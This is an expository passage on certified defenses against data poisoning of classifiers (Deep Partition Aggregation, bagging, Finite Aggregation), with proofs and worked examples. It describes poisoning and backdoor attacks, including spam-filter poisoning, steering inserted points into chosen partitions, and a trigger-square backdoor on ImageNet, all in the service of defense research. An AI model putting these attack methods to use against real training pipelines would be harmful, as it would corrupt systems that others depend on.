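# Certified defenses against inserted training points: partition voting, bagging and differential privacy

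## What does a certificate against inserted training points promise?

A machine-learning classifier learns to label new inputs, such as images or emails, from a training set of labelled examples. Data poisoning is the manipulation of that set by someone who wants the model to behave differently. A certified defense is a training method with a proof that, if the attacker changed no more than a stated number of examples, the model gives the same answer on a given input as it would have given without the attack.

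*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes voting as the most popular strategy. The defender trains many models on different parts or random samples of the data and returns the majority answer. Other defenses rely on differential privacy, a property of training that limits how much any single example can affect the result. There are also certificates for particular learning algorithms, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

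Poisoning is a practical worry because outsiders supply much of the training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes models trained on data that bots scrape from anonymous, unverified sources on the web. It also describes an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes in which the attacker fills spam messages with words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on those messages gives legitimate mail a higher spam score.

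*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives the usual division of attacks by aim. An untargeted attack lowers performance generally. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify specific inputs, and a backdoor attack makes it err only on inputs that contain a hidden trigger pattern. Certificates for single predictions mainly address the targeted case, where the attacker knows the test input in advance and can direct every available change at it.

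### What the attacker may change

Any proof must first specify a threat model, meaning what the attacker can do. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, define five classes of attacker by the edits each may make, up to a fixed number: replacing examples with arbitrary others, flipping labels, adding examples, removing examples, or both adding and removing them.

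*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) measures an attack by the size of the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned training sets, which is the number of examples that appear in one set but not the other. An insertion or a deletion counts as one change. A replacement counts as two, because the attacker deletes the original and inserts a substitute. Relabelling also counts as two, since the same image with a new label is a different example. A guarantee against ten changes therefore covers ten insertions, five replacements, or any mixture that adds up to ten.

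Rose and Oprea count corruptions differently. Their attacker may alter the features and labels of training examples, and even the test input, but may not insert or delete examples, and each altered example counts once. A guarantee for ten corrupted examples in their framework therefore covers ten replacements but not even one added point, so readers need to check what each published number measures before comparing them.

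For many systems, an attacker can more realistically insert training points than change existing ones. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) assumes that an attacker can only add points, because deployed systems constantly collect new reviews, feedback and insurance claims, while changing a stored record would require breaking into the system. The insertion budget, r, is the largest number of examples that the defender assumes an attacker can add to the training set.

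### How a true example does harm

Inspecting incoming examples and throwing out the false ones does not stop an attacker who adds only true ones.

Suppose each input is a single number whose true label is positive if it is at least 0.5 and negative otherwise. The training set holds two points, 0.4 (negative) and 0.8 (positive), and the learner puts its threshold halfway between the highest negative and the lowest positive, at 0.6. The model correctly labels a test input of 0.62 positive. An attacker then adds one correctly labeled point, 0.49 (negative). The threshold moves to 0.645, halfway between 0.49 and 0.8, and the model now mislabels 0.62 as negative.

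A filter that searches for false labels finds none here. An outlier filter also fails, since 0.49 lies close to the existing negative point. Even so, the model has become worse overall, because it now errs on inputs from 0.5 to 0.645 instead of 0.5 to 0.6. The attacker needed to know only the training set, the learning rule and the target. Researchers usually assume the attacker knows these, because a defense that depends on secrecy fails once the secret leaks.

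A truthful insertion is an added example that is genuine and correctly labelled but chosen for its effect on the model. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) works out which test inputs such insertions can affect. If the learner always outputs a rule that fits its training data, the attacker can only flip predictions on inputs where the rules that fit the clean data disagree. In the example, those inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.8, so the attacker cannot flip the prediction for 0.3 or 0.9, no matter how many true points they add.

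The zone can be very large, and how much of it an attacker can exploit depends on the learner. Blum and colleagues consider rules that label one interval between 0 and 1 positive and everything else negative, in a case where every input is truly negative. One learner outputs the longest interval that contains no negative training point. To make it misclassify a chosen input, the attacker adds correctly labeled negatives everywhere except in the gap around that input, until that gap is the longest one left. Unless the data distribution concentrates on particular values, this attack works on practically every test input. With the same task and data, a learner that outputs the shortest consistent interval has almost no inputs open to attack.

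In *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?*, Johny (2026) calls a learner insertion-stable if additional correct examples can only shrink the region on which it errs. He proves that truthful insertions, in any number, never raise the error of such a learner. The halfway rule lacks this property, as the move from 0.6 to 0.645 shows. A rule that puts the threshold at the lowest positive example has it, because true points can only pull that threshold down towards 0.5. But here that rule starts with the threshold at 0.8, so the model gets 0.62 wrong before any attack begins. Johny's condition is sufficient, but he leaves open whether truthful insertions always hurt learners without it.

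### Why a bound on influence needs no test of truth

Certified defenses skip the inspection. They restrict how far a few examples can move the model, and the restriction holds whatever those examples contain.

Let f(D, x) be the label that a training method gives to the test input x after training on the set D. A certificate for x with budget r is a proof that f(D′, x) = f(D, x) for every training set D′ whose symmetric difference from D has at most r elements. These sets include those in which the attacker added mislabelled images, random noise or accurate examples, so nobody has to decide which of the added points are honest. The drawback of this generality is that the defense must also protect against attacks that an inspection would have stopped.

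Checking all the sets D′ one at a time is infeasible. In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) count the trees a defender would have to train in the simpler case of deletions. With 13 training points and up to two removals, the defender would have to train 92 trees. With 1,000 points and up to ten removals, the number is about 10²³. Insertions create even more sets to check, because the attacker can choose the new points from an enormous space of possible inputs.

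The proof therefore has to come from the structure of the training method. Drews and colleagues leave the decision-tree learner unchanged and reason symbolically about whole families of training sets. Voting and differential privacy change the training method. When each model in a vote trains on a separate part of the data, an inserted example can change at most one vote. Under differential privacy, an inserted example can change the probability of any training outcome only by a bounded amount. Both bounds hold regardless of what the inserted example contains.

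### Radius, certified accuracy and median

The certified radius of a prediction is the largest budget for which the defender has a certificate. It is a lower bound on the number of insertions an attacker would need to change the prediction. A prediction with radius 5 may survive 50 insertions even though the defense cannot prove it. A radius of 0 is trivial because it allows no insertions. Some defenses compute the radius exactly, while others estimate the vote from a random sample of models and can guarantee the radius only with high probability.

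Researchers summarise results on a test set by certified accuracy at r, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Suppose the test set has ten inputs. The model gets eight right, with radii 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9, and two wrong, with radii 5 and 12. The wrong predictions don't count at any r, so certified accuracy at r = 0 is 80%, the same as ordinary accuracy. At r = 2 it is 50%, since five of the correct predictions have a radius of 2 or more, and at r = 3 it is 40%.

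The median certified radius is the budget at which certified accuracy falls to 50%, in this case 2. Levine and Feizi report a median of 509 insertions or deletions on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and 9 on CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 small photographs. The median does not exist if certified accuracy starts below 50%, as in one of their CIFAR-10 configurations, where the model classifies only 44.52% of test images correctly without any attack.

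Levine and Feizi note that certified accuracy also lets the attacker use the full budget separately on each test input, even though changing the prediction on one input may take a different set of poisoned examples from changing it on another. A real attacker must choose a single poisoned training set, which may cause fewer errors in total than the curve suggests. A separate kind of proof, the collective certificate, bounds that total.

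### One prediction or the average

Some earlier guarantees against poisoning concern the model's average performance. Steinhardt and colleagues bound the average test loss of a model trained after outlier removal, for any attack that inserts at most a given fraction of points. Their bound is approximate and assumes that there is enough data for training and test error to agree, and that removing outliers hardly affects the clean data.

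A guarantee on average error does not protect every individual input, even when the attacker can insert only correctly labelled points. Blum and colleagues observe that such insertions cannot significantly raise the overall error of a learner that fits all its training data. The longest-interval learner fits all its training data, yet an attacker can make it fail on almost any chosen input. Each target needs its own insertions, so the attacker cannot cause all these failures at once, and the average error barely changes.

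Guarantees on average error can also fail when an adversary adds only correctly labelled points. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) let an adversary read a random sample and double its size with such points. An algorithm with nearly optimal expected error on ordinary random samples can then have an expected error of one in four on fresh test inputs, even for a very simple class of rules. Learners that merely fit all the labels keep their usual error bound, however many correctly labelled points are added.

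In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues introduced what they describe as the first certificate for individual predictions under any kind of poisoning, in their case changed labels. They argue that such a certificate suits loan and parole decisions, where applicants care about their own prediction and average accuracy matters little to them. The certificate requires no assumption about the distribution of training or test data, which is an advantage in security work because an attacker may shape that distribution.

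### Certified predictions can be wrong

A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can be wrong. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) explicitly defines prediction stability without regard to whether the predicted label is correct. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) describes the extreme case of a learner that always answers "negative", whatever its training data, and so has a valid certificate for every input at any budget. Certified accuracy corrects for this on a test set with known labels. For a new input in deployment, the defender sees only the predicted label and the radius, and can't check whether the label is correct.

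Balcan and colleagues show what is needed to certify correctness as well. Their learner outputs a label and a corruption level. The label is guaranteed to be right if the attacker corrupted no more than that fraction of the data and the true rule belongs to a class fixed in advance. Roughly, the learner can certify a label only on inputs where all the low-error rules in the class agree. The condition on the true rule is easy to state for thresholds on a line, but nobody can verify it for photographs or text, which is probably why defenses for neural networks certify only stability.

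The proof also covers only the data that passed through the protected procedure. In Levine and Feizi's variant for label attacks, every model in the ensemble learns from all the unlabelled images, and the method partitions only the labels. This raises accuracy a great deal, but the resulting radius counts only changed labels, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who inserts new images. Likewise, a guarantee does not cover a feature extractor that the defender trained beforehand on other data, if an attacker could have tampered with that data.

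Small leaks between the parts of the training set matter too. Levine and Feizi found that the existing code for one of their baseline networks computed its normalisation constants, the averages used to rescale pixel values, from the entire training set, even when it trained on a small subset. One inserted image could therefore have affected every model in the vote, so they recomputed the constants separately for each part. They also sorted the examples and fixed the random seeds, because their proof requires each model to be a deterministic function of its own data.

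A certificate applies to one exact test input. If an attacker adds a backdoor trigger to an image, the altered image is a new input with its own radius. A large radius for the altered image rules out that the inserted training points caused the prediction, but not that a model trained on clean data would also have misclassified it.

### Certifying from data that may already contain poison

Researchers compute radii on clean benchmark data to determine what an attacker could do next. A defender has only the received set, which may already contain the attacker's points, and wants to know whether the prediction would have been the same without them. A radius measured in symmetric difference covers both cases because it counts both added and removed points.

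If the attacker added up to r points to the clean set, deleting those points from the received set recovers it. In Drews and colleagues' framing, a defender who suspects ten planted examples, without knowing which, considers the received set and every set left after removing ten. Levine and Feizi's theorem covers insertions and deletions together, so the defender can apply it starting from the received set. If the radius computed there is at least r, the unknown clean set lies within it, and training on that set gives the same prediction. A radius that covered only insertions would not help, because it would bound the effect of adding more points to a set the attacker had already changed.

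The threshold example shows why a valid certificate cannot mislead the defender. The received set is 0.4, 0.49 and 0.8, and the model labels 0.62 negative. Deleting 0.49 turns the label positive, so no valid certificate can give this prediction a radius of 1.

The attacker can lower the radius that the defender computes. In partition voting, each insertion changes at most one vote, so it reduces the computed radius by at most one. Suppose a prediction would have had radius 10 on the clean data. After four insertions, the defender still computes a radius of at least 6, which is enough to certify the prediction against those four. After eight insertions, the prediction is still the clean one, but the computed radius may be only 2, so the defender can no longer prove that eight insertions made no difference.

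## How does voting over separate partitions give a certificate?

The standard method of partition voting is Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. The defender chooses the number of partitions k, an ordinary learning algorithm, and a hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns any example into a whole number. The defender then takes four steps.

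1. Hash every training example and divide the result by k. The remainder, a number from 0 to k − 1, is the example's partition.
2. Train one base model on each partition, using only the examples in it.
3. Give a new input to all k base models and count the votes for each class.
4. Return the class with the most votes. If classes tie for first place, return the one that comes first in a fixed numbering of the classes.

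Levine and Feizi hash an image by adding up its pixel values, and the remainder after dividing by k determines its partition. With k = 50, an image whose pixels add up to 104,233 goes to partition 33, whatever else the training set contains. They recommend a hash whose range is much larger than k, so that the partitions have similar sizes. Uneven partitions would not invalidate the guarantee, but they would leave some base models with very few training examples.

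The defender combines votes because one poisoned model with extreme values could shift an average of the models' weights or raw scores a long way. Levine and Feizi contrast DPA with federated averaging, which trains many models on separate data and periodically averages their weights. They expect a guarantee for that method to be hard to derive because a deep network's outputs depend on its weights in a highly non-linear way.

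### Earlier ensembles had no proof

Voting over models trained on different samples is much older than the guarantee. In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) drew random samples with replacement from a training set, each as large as the set. He grew a decision tree on each sample and took a plurality vote, with ties going to the lowest class label. His aim was accuracy, and on seven small data sets a vote over 50 trees cut the error of a single tree by 6% to 43%.

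In 2011 Biggio and colleagues tried the same method against poisoning, in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*. They reasoned that poisoned points behave like outliers, whose influence bagging can reduce, and tested this on a spam filter and a web intrusion detector. They called their results preliminary but promising. Levine and Feizi class this work as an empirical defense because it gives no certificate.

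With disjoint partitions, an inserted example can influence only one of the k voters. Breiman's bootstrap samples would make a poor basis for a certificate. When the defender draws n examples with replacement from a set of n, any given example appears in about 63% of the samples, so a single insertion could influence most of the voters.

### The theorem and its proof

Let a be the winning class for a test input x, and let v_b be the number of base models that vote for class b. Set t_b = 1 if class b comes before a in the numbering, so that b would win a tie against a, and t_b = 0 otherwise. The certified radius is

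R = ⌊ (v_a − max(v_b + t_b)) / 2 ⌋

where the maximum runs over every class b other than a, and the brackets mean rounding down. Levine and Feizi prove that the ensemble still predicts a after training on any set D′ whose symmetric difference from the original set D has at most R elements.

Let D′ be any dataset that differs from D by r insertions or deletions, with r no larger than R. Each changed example has one hash value and so belongs to one partition, which means at most r of the k partitions differ between D and D′. The remaining partitions hold the same examples in both, and a deterministic learner trains the same base model from the same examples. So at most r votes differ.

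At worst, all r of those votes move from a to a single rival b. Class a then keeps at least v_a − r votes, while b has at most v_b + r. Class a still wins as long as

v_a − r ≥ v_b + r + t_b

for every rival b. Rearranging gives 2r ≤ v_a − (v_b + t_b), which holds for every rival whenever r ≤ R. This completes the proof.

The number of inserted examples matters only because it limits how many partitions can change. An attacker who adds a thousand examples that all hash to partition 7 still changes at most one vote. The same is true of a thousand copies of one image, because identical images have identical hashes. A prediction with radius R therefore survives any number of insertions that land in at most R partitions.

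### A vote of 30 to 12

Suppose k = 50, and 30 base models label a test image "cat", 12 label it "dog", and the other 8 votes are scattered over other classes. Cat leads dog by 18 votes. If cat comes before dog in the class numbering, cat wins ties and the radius is 18/2 = 9. If dog comes first, the formula adds one vote to dog's total, so the gap shrinks to 17 and the radius is 8.5 rounded down, or 8.

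The table follows an attacker whose every insertion turns one cat vote into a dog vote.

| Insertions | Cat votes | Dog votes | Prediction if cat wins ties | Prediction if dog wins ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 12 | cat | cat |
| 8 | 22 | 20 | cat | cat |
| 9 | 21 | 21 | cat | dog |
| 10 | 20 | 22 | dog | dog |

An insertion that turns a cat vote into a dog vote closes the gap by two, which is why the formula divides by two. Turning one of the 8 scattered votes into a dog vote would close it by only one.

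*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives the same bound in terms of vote shares. One poisoned example narrows the gap between two classes' shares by at most 2/k. Here cat has 60% of the votes and dog has 24%, a gap of 36 percentage points. Each insertion closes at most 4 points, so closing the gap again takes at least 9 insertions.

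The formula includes every rival class because two classes with the same number of votes can limit the radius differently. Suppose instead that the 50 votes split into 30 for cat, 10 for dog and 10 for bird, and that dog loses ties to cat while bird wins them. Dog alone would allow a radius of 10, but bird limits it to 9.

Nobody can prove a radius larger than R from the vote counts alone. If one well-chosen example could switch any base model's vote to the runner-up, an attacker could change the prediction by inserting one example into each of R + 1 partitions whose models vote for the winner.

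### Why no radius exceeds k/2

The widest possible gap is k votes, when every base model agrees. The certified radius is then k/2 if the winner wins ties and (k − 1)/2 if it loses them, rounded down in both cases. With 50 partitions, the largest possible certified radius is 25, or 24 for a class that loses ties.

The limit comes from majority voting, because an attacker who controls 26 of 50 votes decides the outcome no matter how confident the other 24 models are.

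To certify r insertions, a defender therefore needs at least 2r partitions, so each base model gets at most n/(2r) examples on average. For 500 insertions and a training set of 50,000 images, the defender must train at least 1,000 models on about 50 images each. With 1,000 models, the certificate reaches 500 only on inputs where all the models agree and the tie-breaking rule favors the winning class.

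*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how severe this tradeoff becomes when labels are scarce. On Cora-ML, a citation network whose documents fall into seven classes, splitting the training labels into 281 partitions leaves about four labelled documents in each. A typical base model is therefore trained without examples of at least three classes. The vote can certify against at most 140 changed labels, but models this weak rarely agree enough to come near that limit.

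### What may decide an example's partition

The proof requires each example's partition to depend only on that example, not on the other examples, their order or their number.

One inserted example can change every partition if the defender sorts the data and deals the examples out in turn, although this keeps the partitions nearly equal in size. Suppose the defender deals six sorted examples, A to F, into the partitions {A, D}, {B, E} and {C, F}. If an attacker inserts an example Z that falls between C and D in the sorted order, the partitions become {A, Z, F}, {B, D} and {C, E}. All three votes could change, so the theorem no longer applies.

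Levine and Feizi's variant for label attacks sorts the images and assigns them to partitions in turn. This is safe because an attacker who changes only labels cannot change the images or their order.

The certificate can also fail if the number of partitions, k, depends on the size of the data set. Suppose a defender wants about 100 examples per model and sets k to the number of examples divided by 100, rounded down. With 5,099 examples k is 50, and with one more it is 51. An image with hash 5,000 then moves from partition 0 to partition 2, because the defender divides by 51 instead of 50. About 98% of the other examples also move, so almost every base model gets a different training set. The defender must therefore fix k before seeing the data.

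The same caution applies to anything else the defender derives from the whole training set, such as a learning rate tuned on it.

However, an item's partition may depend on data that the attacker cannot change. Gosch and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for data whose items are not independent. They require only that no item the attacker can change affects the partition of another such item. For example, they assign each edge in a graph to a partition by hashing the features of the two nodes it connects. This is valid because their attacker can change edges and labels but not node features. An attacker who could edit a node's features could move all of its edges to other partitions at once.

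Their version also covers schemes that place each example in several partitions. If one change can affect d partitions, the defender can certify r changes only when d × r is at most R.

### Training must be repeatable

The proof also requires an untouched partition to produce the same base model every time. If training were random, the votes of partitions the attacker did not reach could also change.

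Neural networks need care here because their training is normally random and depends on the order of the examples. Stochastic gradient descent updates the network after each small batch, so the same images in a different order give a different network. An attacker's file might also change the order in which a program reads the other files. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images inside each partition by pixel values, then by label, so that the order within an untouched partition stays the same whatever the attacker adds elsewhere.

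Levine and Feizi also fix the random seed, the number that determines all the "random" choices in training. They use each partition's number as its seed. The proof still holds because the seed does not depend on the data, and accuracy is slightly better than with one shared seed. They found that models sharing a seed tended to make the same mistakes, even though the models were trained on separate data. They suspect that a shared seed causes the same pattern of random image cropping in every model's training, which biases the models in the same direction.

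A fixed seed may not be enough if the defender trains on different kinds of hardware. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a test of a PyTorch random-number function on five types of graphics processor, using the same seed. All five produced identical lists of up to 40,960 numbers, but at 40,961 numbers, one older type's list differed from the rest.

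Training on different types of processor could undermine a certificate in practice. Suppose a scheduler sends each training job to whichever processor is free. An insertion that makes one partition's training run slightly longer could then move another partition's job to a different type of processor. The second partition would hold the same examples but produce a different model. A defender can avoid this by using one type of processor for every model.

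### An attacker who knows the hash

The hash does not need to be secret. Under the pixel-sum rule, an attacker can move an image from partition 10 to partition 12 by brightening one pixel by two units. An attacker using only unaltered, genuine photographs can search for one with the right remainder, which takes about 50 tries on average with 50 partitions.

The attacker can send each inserted point to a different partition whose base model currently votes for the winner. The proof already assumes that every insertion can land in a different partition and move a vote from the winner to its closest rival, so the radius needs no adjustment.

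Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, think the pixel-sum rule has misled researchers into assuming that attackers can always easily target a particular base model. They replace it with a randomly weighted sum of the pixels, modulo a prime larger than 2⁴⁸. With two such sums as each image's hash, the chance that any two of their 1,281,167 training images share a hash is about 10⁻¹⁷. Unique hashes also speed up training preparation, since the defender can sort images by hash instead of comparing them pixel by pixel.

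A hash that the attacker cannot predict makes an attack harder. In the 30-to-12 example, nine insertions landing at random would reach about eight different partitions on average, and only about five of those would have models that vote for cat. The certified radius is still 9, because the theorem assumes the worst case, in which each insertion lands in a different partition whose model votes for cat.

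### One example may not turn a model

The certificate is also conservative about the base models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies its key worst-case assumption for label poisoning, which is that changing a single label can change a base model's prediction. Changing a real model's prediction may take several label changes.

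Mohgaonkar and colleagues use this to certify predictions against more label changes. For each base model and each other class, they calculate the fewest label changes that would make the model vote for that class. They then find the smallest set of changes that alters the ensemble's prediction. In the cat example, with cat winning ties, an attacker must change the votes of at least ten models. If every model needed three label changes, the attacker would need 30, and the prediction would be safe against 29 instead of 9. The method requires base models simple enough for this analysis, and it does not cover inserted examples.

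Wang and Feizi observed the same slack on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They pasted a black square on 32 randomly chosen training images and relabelled them as one target class. A single model trained on this data assigned 70.27% of validation images with the square to the target class. DPA with 16 partitions assigned only 22.51% to it, even though it can certify a prediction against at most 8 changes.

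The same ensemble gave less protection against attacks that altered more images. With 128 altered images, the attack succeeded 83.50% of the time. Wang and Feizi chose the poisoned images at random rather than targeting particular partitions, so a careful attacker might have succeeded with fewer.

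## Can overlapping subsets or better voting rules certify more points?

DPA's radius assumes that every insertion reaches a different model that votes for the winner, and that each of those models switches to the closest rival. Later methods certify more points by restricting which votes the attacker can change, or by counting the votes differently. Another approach keeps each radius the same and bounds the total number of predictions that a single poisoned training set can change.

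### Bagging on small random subsamples

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved a certificate for bagging in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*. The defender draws each subsample at random with replacement, as Breiman did, but keeps it far smaller than the training set. With n = 50,000 training examples and s = 500 in each subsample, any one example appears in about 1% of the subsamples.

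The certificate applies to an idealised vote, in which the ensemble returns the class with the largest vote share. A class's vote share is the probability that a base model trained on a fresh random subsample predicts that class. This probability already averages over any randomness in training, so, unlike DPA, the method does not require repeatable training.

Suppose that on the clean data the winning class has share p1 and the runner-up has share p2. The attacker inserts r examples, so the defender now draws from n + r. One draw misses all the insertions with probability n/(n + r), and a whole subsample misses them with probability

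q = (n / (n + r))^s

A subsample without any inserted example has the same distribution as a subsample of the clean data. Models trained on such subsamples still give p1 of their votes to the winner and p2 to the runner-up. The defender knows nothing about the remaining models, a fraction 1 − q of the total, and has to assume that they all vote for the runner-up. The winner then keeps a share of at least q·p1, and the runner-up has at most q·p2 + (1 − q). The prediction holds if

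q·p1 > q·p2 + 1 − q, which is the same as q > 1 / (1 + p1 − p2).

No other class can overtake the winner sooner, since every other class starts with a smaller share than the runner-up. Solving for r gives

r < n · ((1 + p1 − p2)^(1/s) − 1).

This agrees with the insertion-only result of Jia and colleagues, apart from two tiny corrections for the fact that a vote share must be a whole multiple of 1/n^s. They prove it using the Neyman-Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, and their general theorem also covers deletions and replacements. They also prove that the radius is essentially the best possible. For any larger budget, some learning algorithm with the same vote shares would give a different prediction, or a tie, on some poisoned training set.

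With n = 50,000, s = 500, p1 = 0.8 and p2 = 0.1, the prediction holds as long as q stays above 1/1.7, or 0.5882. With 53 insertions, q is 0.5888, so the winner keeps at least 47.10% of the vote and the runner-up gets at most 47.01%. With 54 insertions, q falls to 0.5829 and the runner-up could win by 47.5% to 46.6%, so the certified radius is 53.

DPA with parts of the same size has 100 models, and a vote of 80 to 10 gives a radius of only 35. Part of the difference arises because a DPA attacker can direct every insertion at a model that votes for the winner, so changing 35% of the models closes the gap. In bagging, the insertions land in subsamples at random. They spoil some models that already vote for the runner-up or for other classes, so the attacker has to spoil about 41% of the models. Random drawing also puts several insertions into the same subsample, so 53 insertions, each in about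 1% of the subsamples, together reach only 41% of them.

The radius is roughly (n/s) · ln(1 + p1 − p2), so doubling the subsample size halves the radius unless the larger subsamples widen the vote gap. With these values of n and s, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of at most 69, compared with at most 50 for DPA.

For the same vote, the published formulas certify 120 deletions but only 43 replacements. Deletions do less damage because they only shrink the clean data, while a replacement both deletes a point and inserts one. Jia and colleagues count a replacement as one change, whereas Levine and Feizi count it as two.

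### The certificate can fail, with small probability

Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, because the example has 50,000^500 possible subsamples and the defender trains perhaps 1,000 models. The observed votes are a sample from the idealised vote, just as a poll is a sample from an electorate.

Jia and colleagues therefore use the votes to compute a lower bound on p1 and an upper bound on p2, and put those bounds into the formula. The bounds come from the Clopper-Pearson method, which gives exact confidence limits for a proportion. If the two bounds cross, their defense abstains.

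The same 1,000 models are used for all the test images, so an unlucky draw could make many certificates wrong at once. Jia and colleagues divide a total error probability of 0.1% equally among the 10,000 test images, so the probability that all the certificates are correct is at least 99.9%.

This caution shrinks the radius. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 models vote for the winner and 100 for the runner-up in a ten-class problem. At the confidence level needed for 10,000 test images, the lower bound on p1 is about 72% and the upper bound on p2 is about 16%, so the radius drops from 53 to 44. More models would tighten the bounds, but the amount of training would grow in proportion.

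The theorem guarantees that the winner of the idealised vote stays ahead on the poisoned data, but at the edge of the radius its lead may be less than a tenth of a percentage point. With a lead that small, a defender who trains 1,000 models on the poisoned data can easily see the wrong class win.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* raises the related objection that the 0.1% limit applies to a fixed number of test inputs. A deployed service may answer queries indefinitely, and the chance of at least one wrong certificate grows as it does. A DPA certificate has no error probability, so the number of queries does not matter.

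### Bagging against DPA in experiments

Jia and colleagues train 1,000 models on 100 MNIST images each and certify 91.1% of test images as correct against 100 changes of any kind. DPA with 1,200 partitions of about 50 images each certifies 92.11% against 100 insertions or deletions.

These two numbers are for different budgets. The bagging figure is for 100 replacements, which equal 200 changes in DPA's count, and DPA's certified accuracy at 200 changes is 86.45%. So bagging seems to do better against replacements. Its certified accuracy against insertions alone would also be somewhat above 91.1%, because insertions do less damage than replacements.

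The published CIFAR-10 comparison favours DPA but doesn't settle which method is better. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* reports certified accuracy of more than 46% for DPA with 10 poisoned examples and about 34% with 20, against less than 40% and less than 25% for bagging. The same difference in counting applies here. Ten replacements are 20 changes for DPA, so bagging's figure for 10 poisoned examples should be compared with DPA's 34%. The published bagging numbers are too low for inserted points, but these results don't show by how much. The networks and subset sizes also differ between the studies.

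Better base models help bagging a great deal. With only 100 images per subsample, Jia and colleagues considerably raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by using features from a network that others had trained on ImageNet. They assumed this network was clean.

### Finite Aggregation: splitting finer and sharing the pieces

Bagging benefits from spreading each inserted example across many models, but the defender can only estimate its certificate by sampling. Finite Aggregation (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) keeps some of that benefit without the sampling error. Its second parameter, d, is the number of base models trained on each example.

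1. Split. Hash the training examples into k × d small partitions.
2. Spread. Copy each partition into d of k × d subsets, following a rule fixed in advance. Each subset receives exactly d partitions.
3. Vote. Train one base model on each subset and take the plurality vote over all k × d models.

With k = 50 and d = 32 on CIFAR-10, the defender makes 1,600 partitions of about 31 images. Each subset combines 32 of them, so each model trains on about 1,000 images, as many as in DPA with 50 partitions. The spreading rule adds each of 32 fixed offsets to a partition's number, wrapping around at 1,600, to get the 32 subsets that include it. If one offset is 5, partition 10 goes into subset 15. With d = 1 the method is the same as DPA.

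An inserted example lands in one partition and affects the d models trained on it. The defender assumes the attacker controls all of them. In DPA the attacker would pick a model that votes for the winner, but here the attacker has to take the d models as a group, and the defender knows in advance how each group votes.

For partition j, let a be the share of its d models that vote for the winner and b the share that vote for a given rival. As in DPA, capturing a winner's vote closes the gap by two and capturing a third class's vote closes it by one, while a model that already votes for the rival contributes nothing. Measured as a share of all votes, one insertion into partition j closes the gap by at most

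(1 + a − b) / k.

In DPA the corresponding figure is always 2/k, and this expression reaches 2/k only if the whole bundle votes for the winner. To certify a budget r, the defender computes the expression for every partition, adds up the r largest values, and checks that the total does not exceed the winner's lead, with a small allowance for ties. The check must succeed for every rival class. Overlap between bundles only helps the defender, since the attacker gains nothing by taking over the same model twice.

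Scaling the earlier vote of 30 for cat and 12 for dog up to 1,600 models gives 960 votes for cat, 384 for dog and 256 for other classes, so cat leads dog by 576 votes. If the attacker could choose 32 cat models with each insertion, every insertion would close the lead by 64 votes and the radius would be 9, as in DPA. If even the bundles most favourable to the attacker hold 26 cat models, 3 dog models and 3 others, each insertion closes the lead by at most 55 votes and the radius is 10. If every bundle divided its votes in the same proportions as the whole ensemble, the radius would be 13.

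These numbers explain why d has to be fairly large. With d = 2, if 60% of the models vote cat, at least a fifth of the bundles consist of two cat models, and an attacker with a small budget would need only those. Larger bundles resemble the full set of models more closely. As d grows, the method approaches a form of bagging in which each example enters each subset independently with probability 1/k.

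The experiments match this pattern. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 5, the gain over DPA was below one percentage point at every reported budget. With d = 32, certified accuracy at 10 changes rose from 46.44% to 50.31%. On MNIST with k = 1,200 and d = 32, certified accuracy at 300 changes rose from 77.12% to 80.17%. The largest gain, 4.77 points, was on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. With k = 100 and d = 32, certified accuracy at 15 changes rose from 30.19% to 34.96%.

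Accuracy on clean data hardly changed, because each model still trains on the same amount of data. But the gain shrinks as the budget nears its limit. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, where the maximum radius is 25, it was only 0.57 points at 20 changes. A prediction with such a large radius needs a nearly unanimous vote, so every bundle consists almost entirely of the winner's supporters.

The method needs d times as many models of the same size. The best CIFAR-10 result above took 1,600 networks instead of 50, and the MNIST result took 38,400 instead of 1,200. The certified radius was larger than DPA's formula gives for the same votes on 37.92% of CIFAR-10 test images, by 1.18 on average, and on 58.01% of MNIST test images, by 17.91 on average.

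### Run-Off Election: a second round between the top two

DPA counts only each model's top-scoring class. In the vote of 30 for cat and 12 for dog, the other 8 models barely affect the certificate, although they also compute scores for cat and dog.

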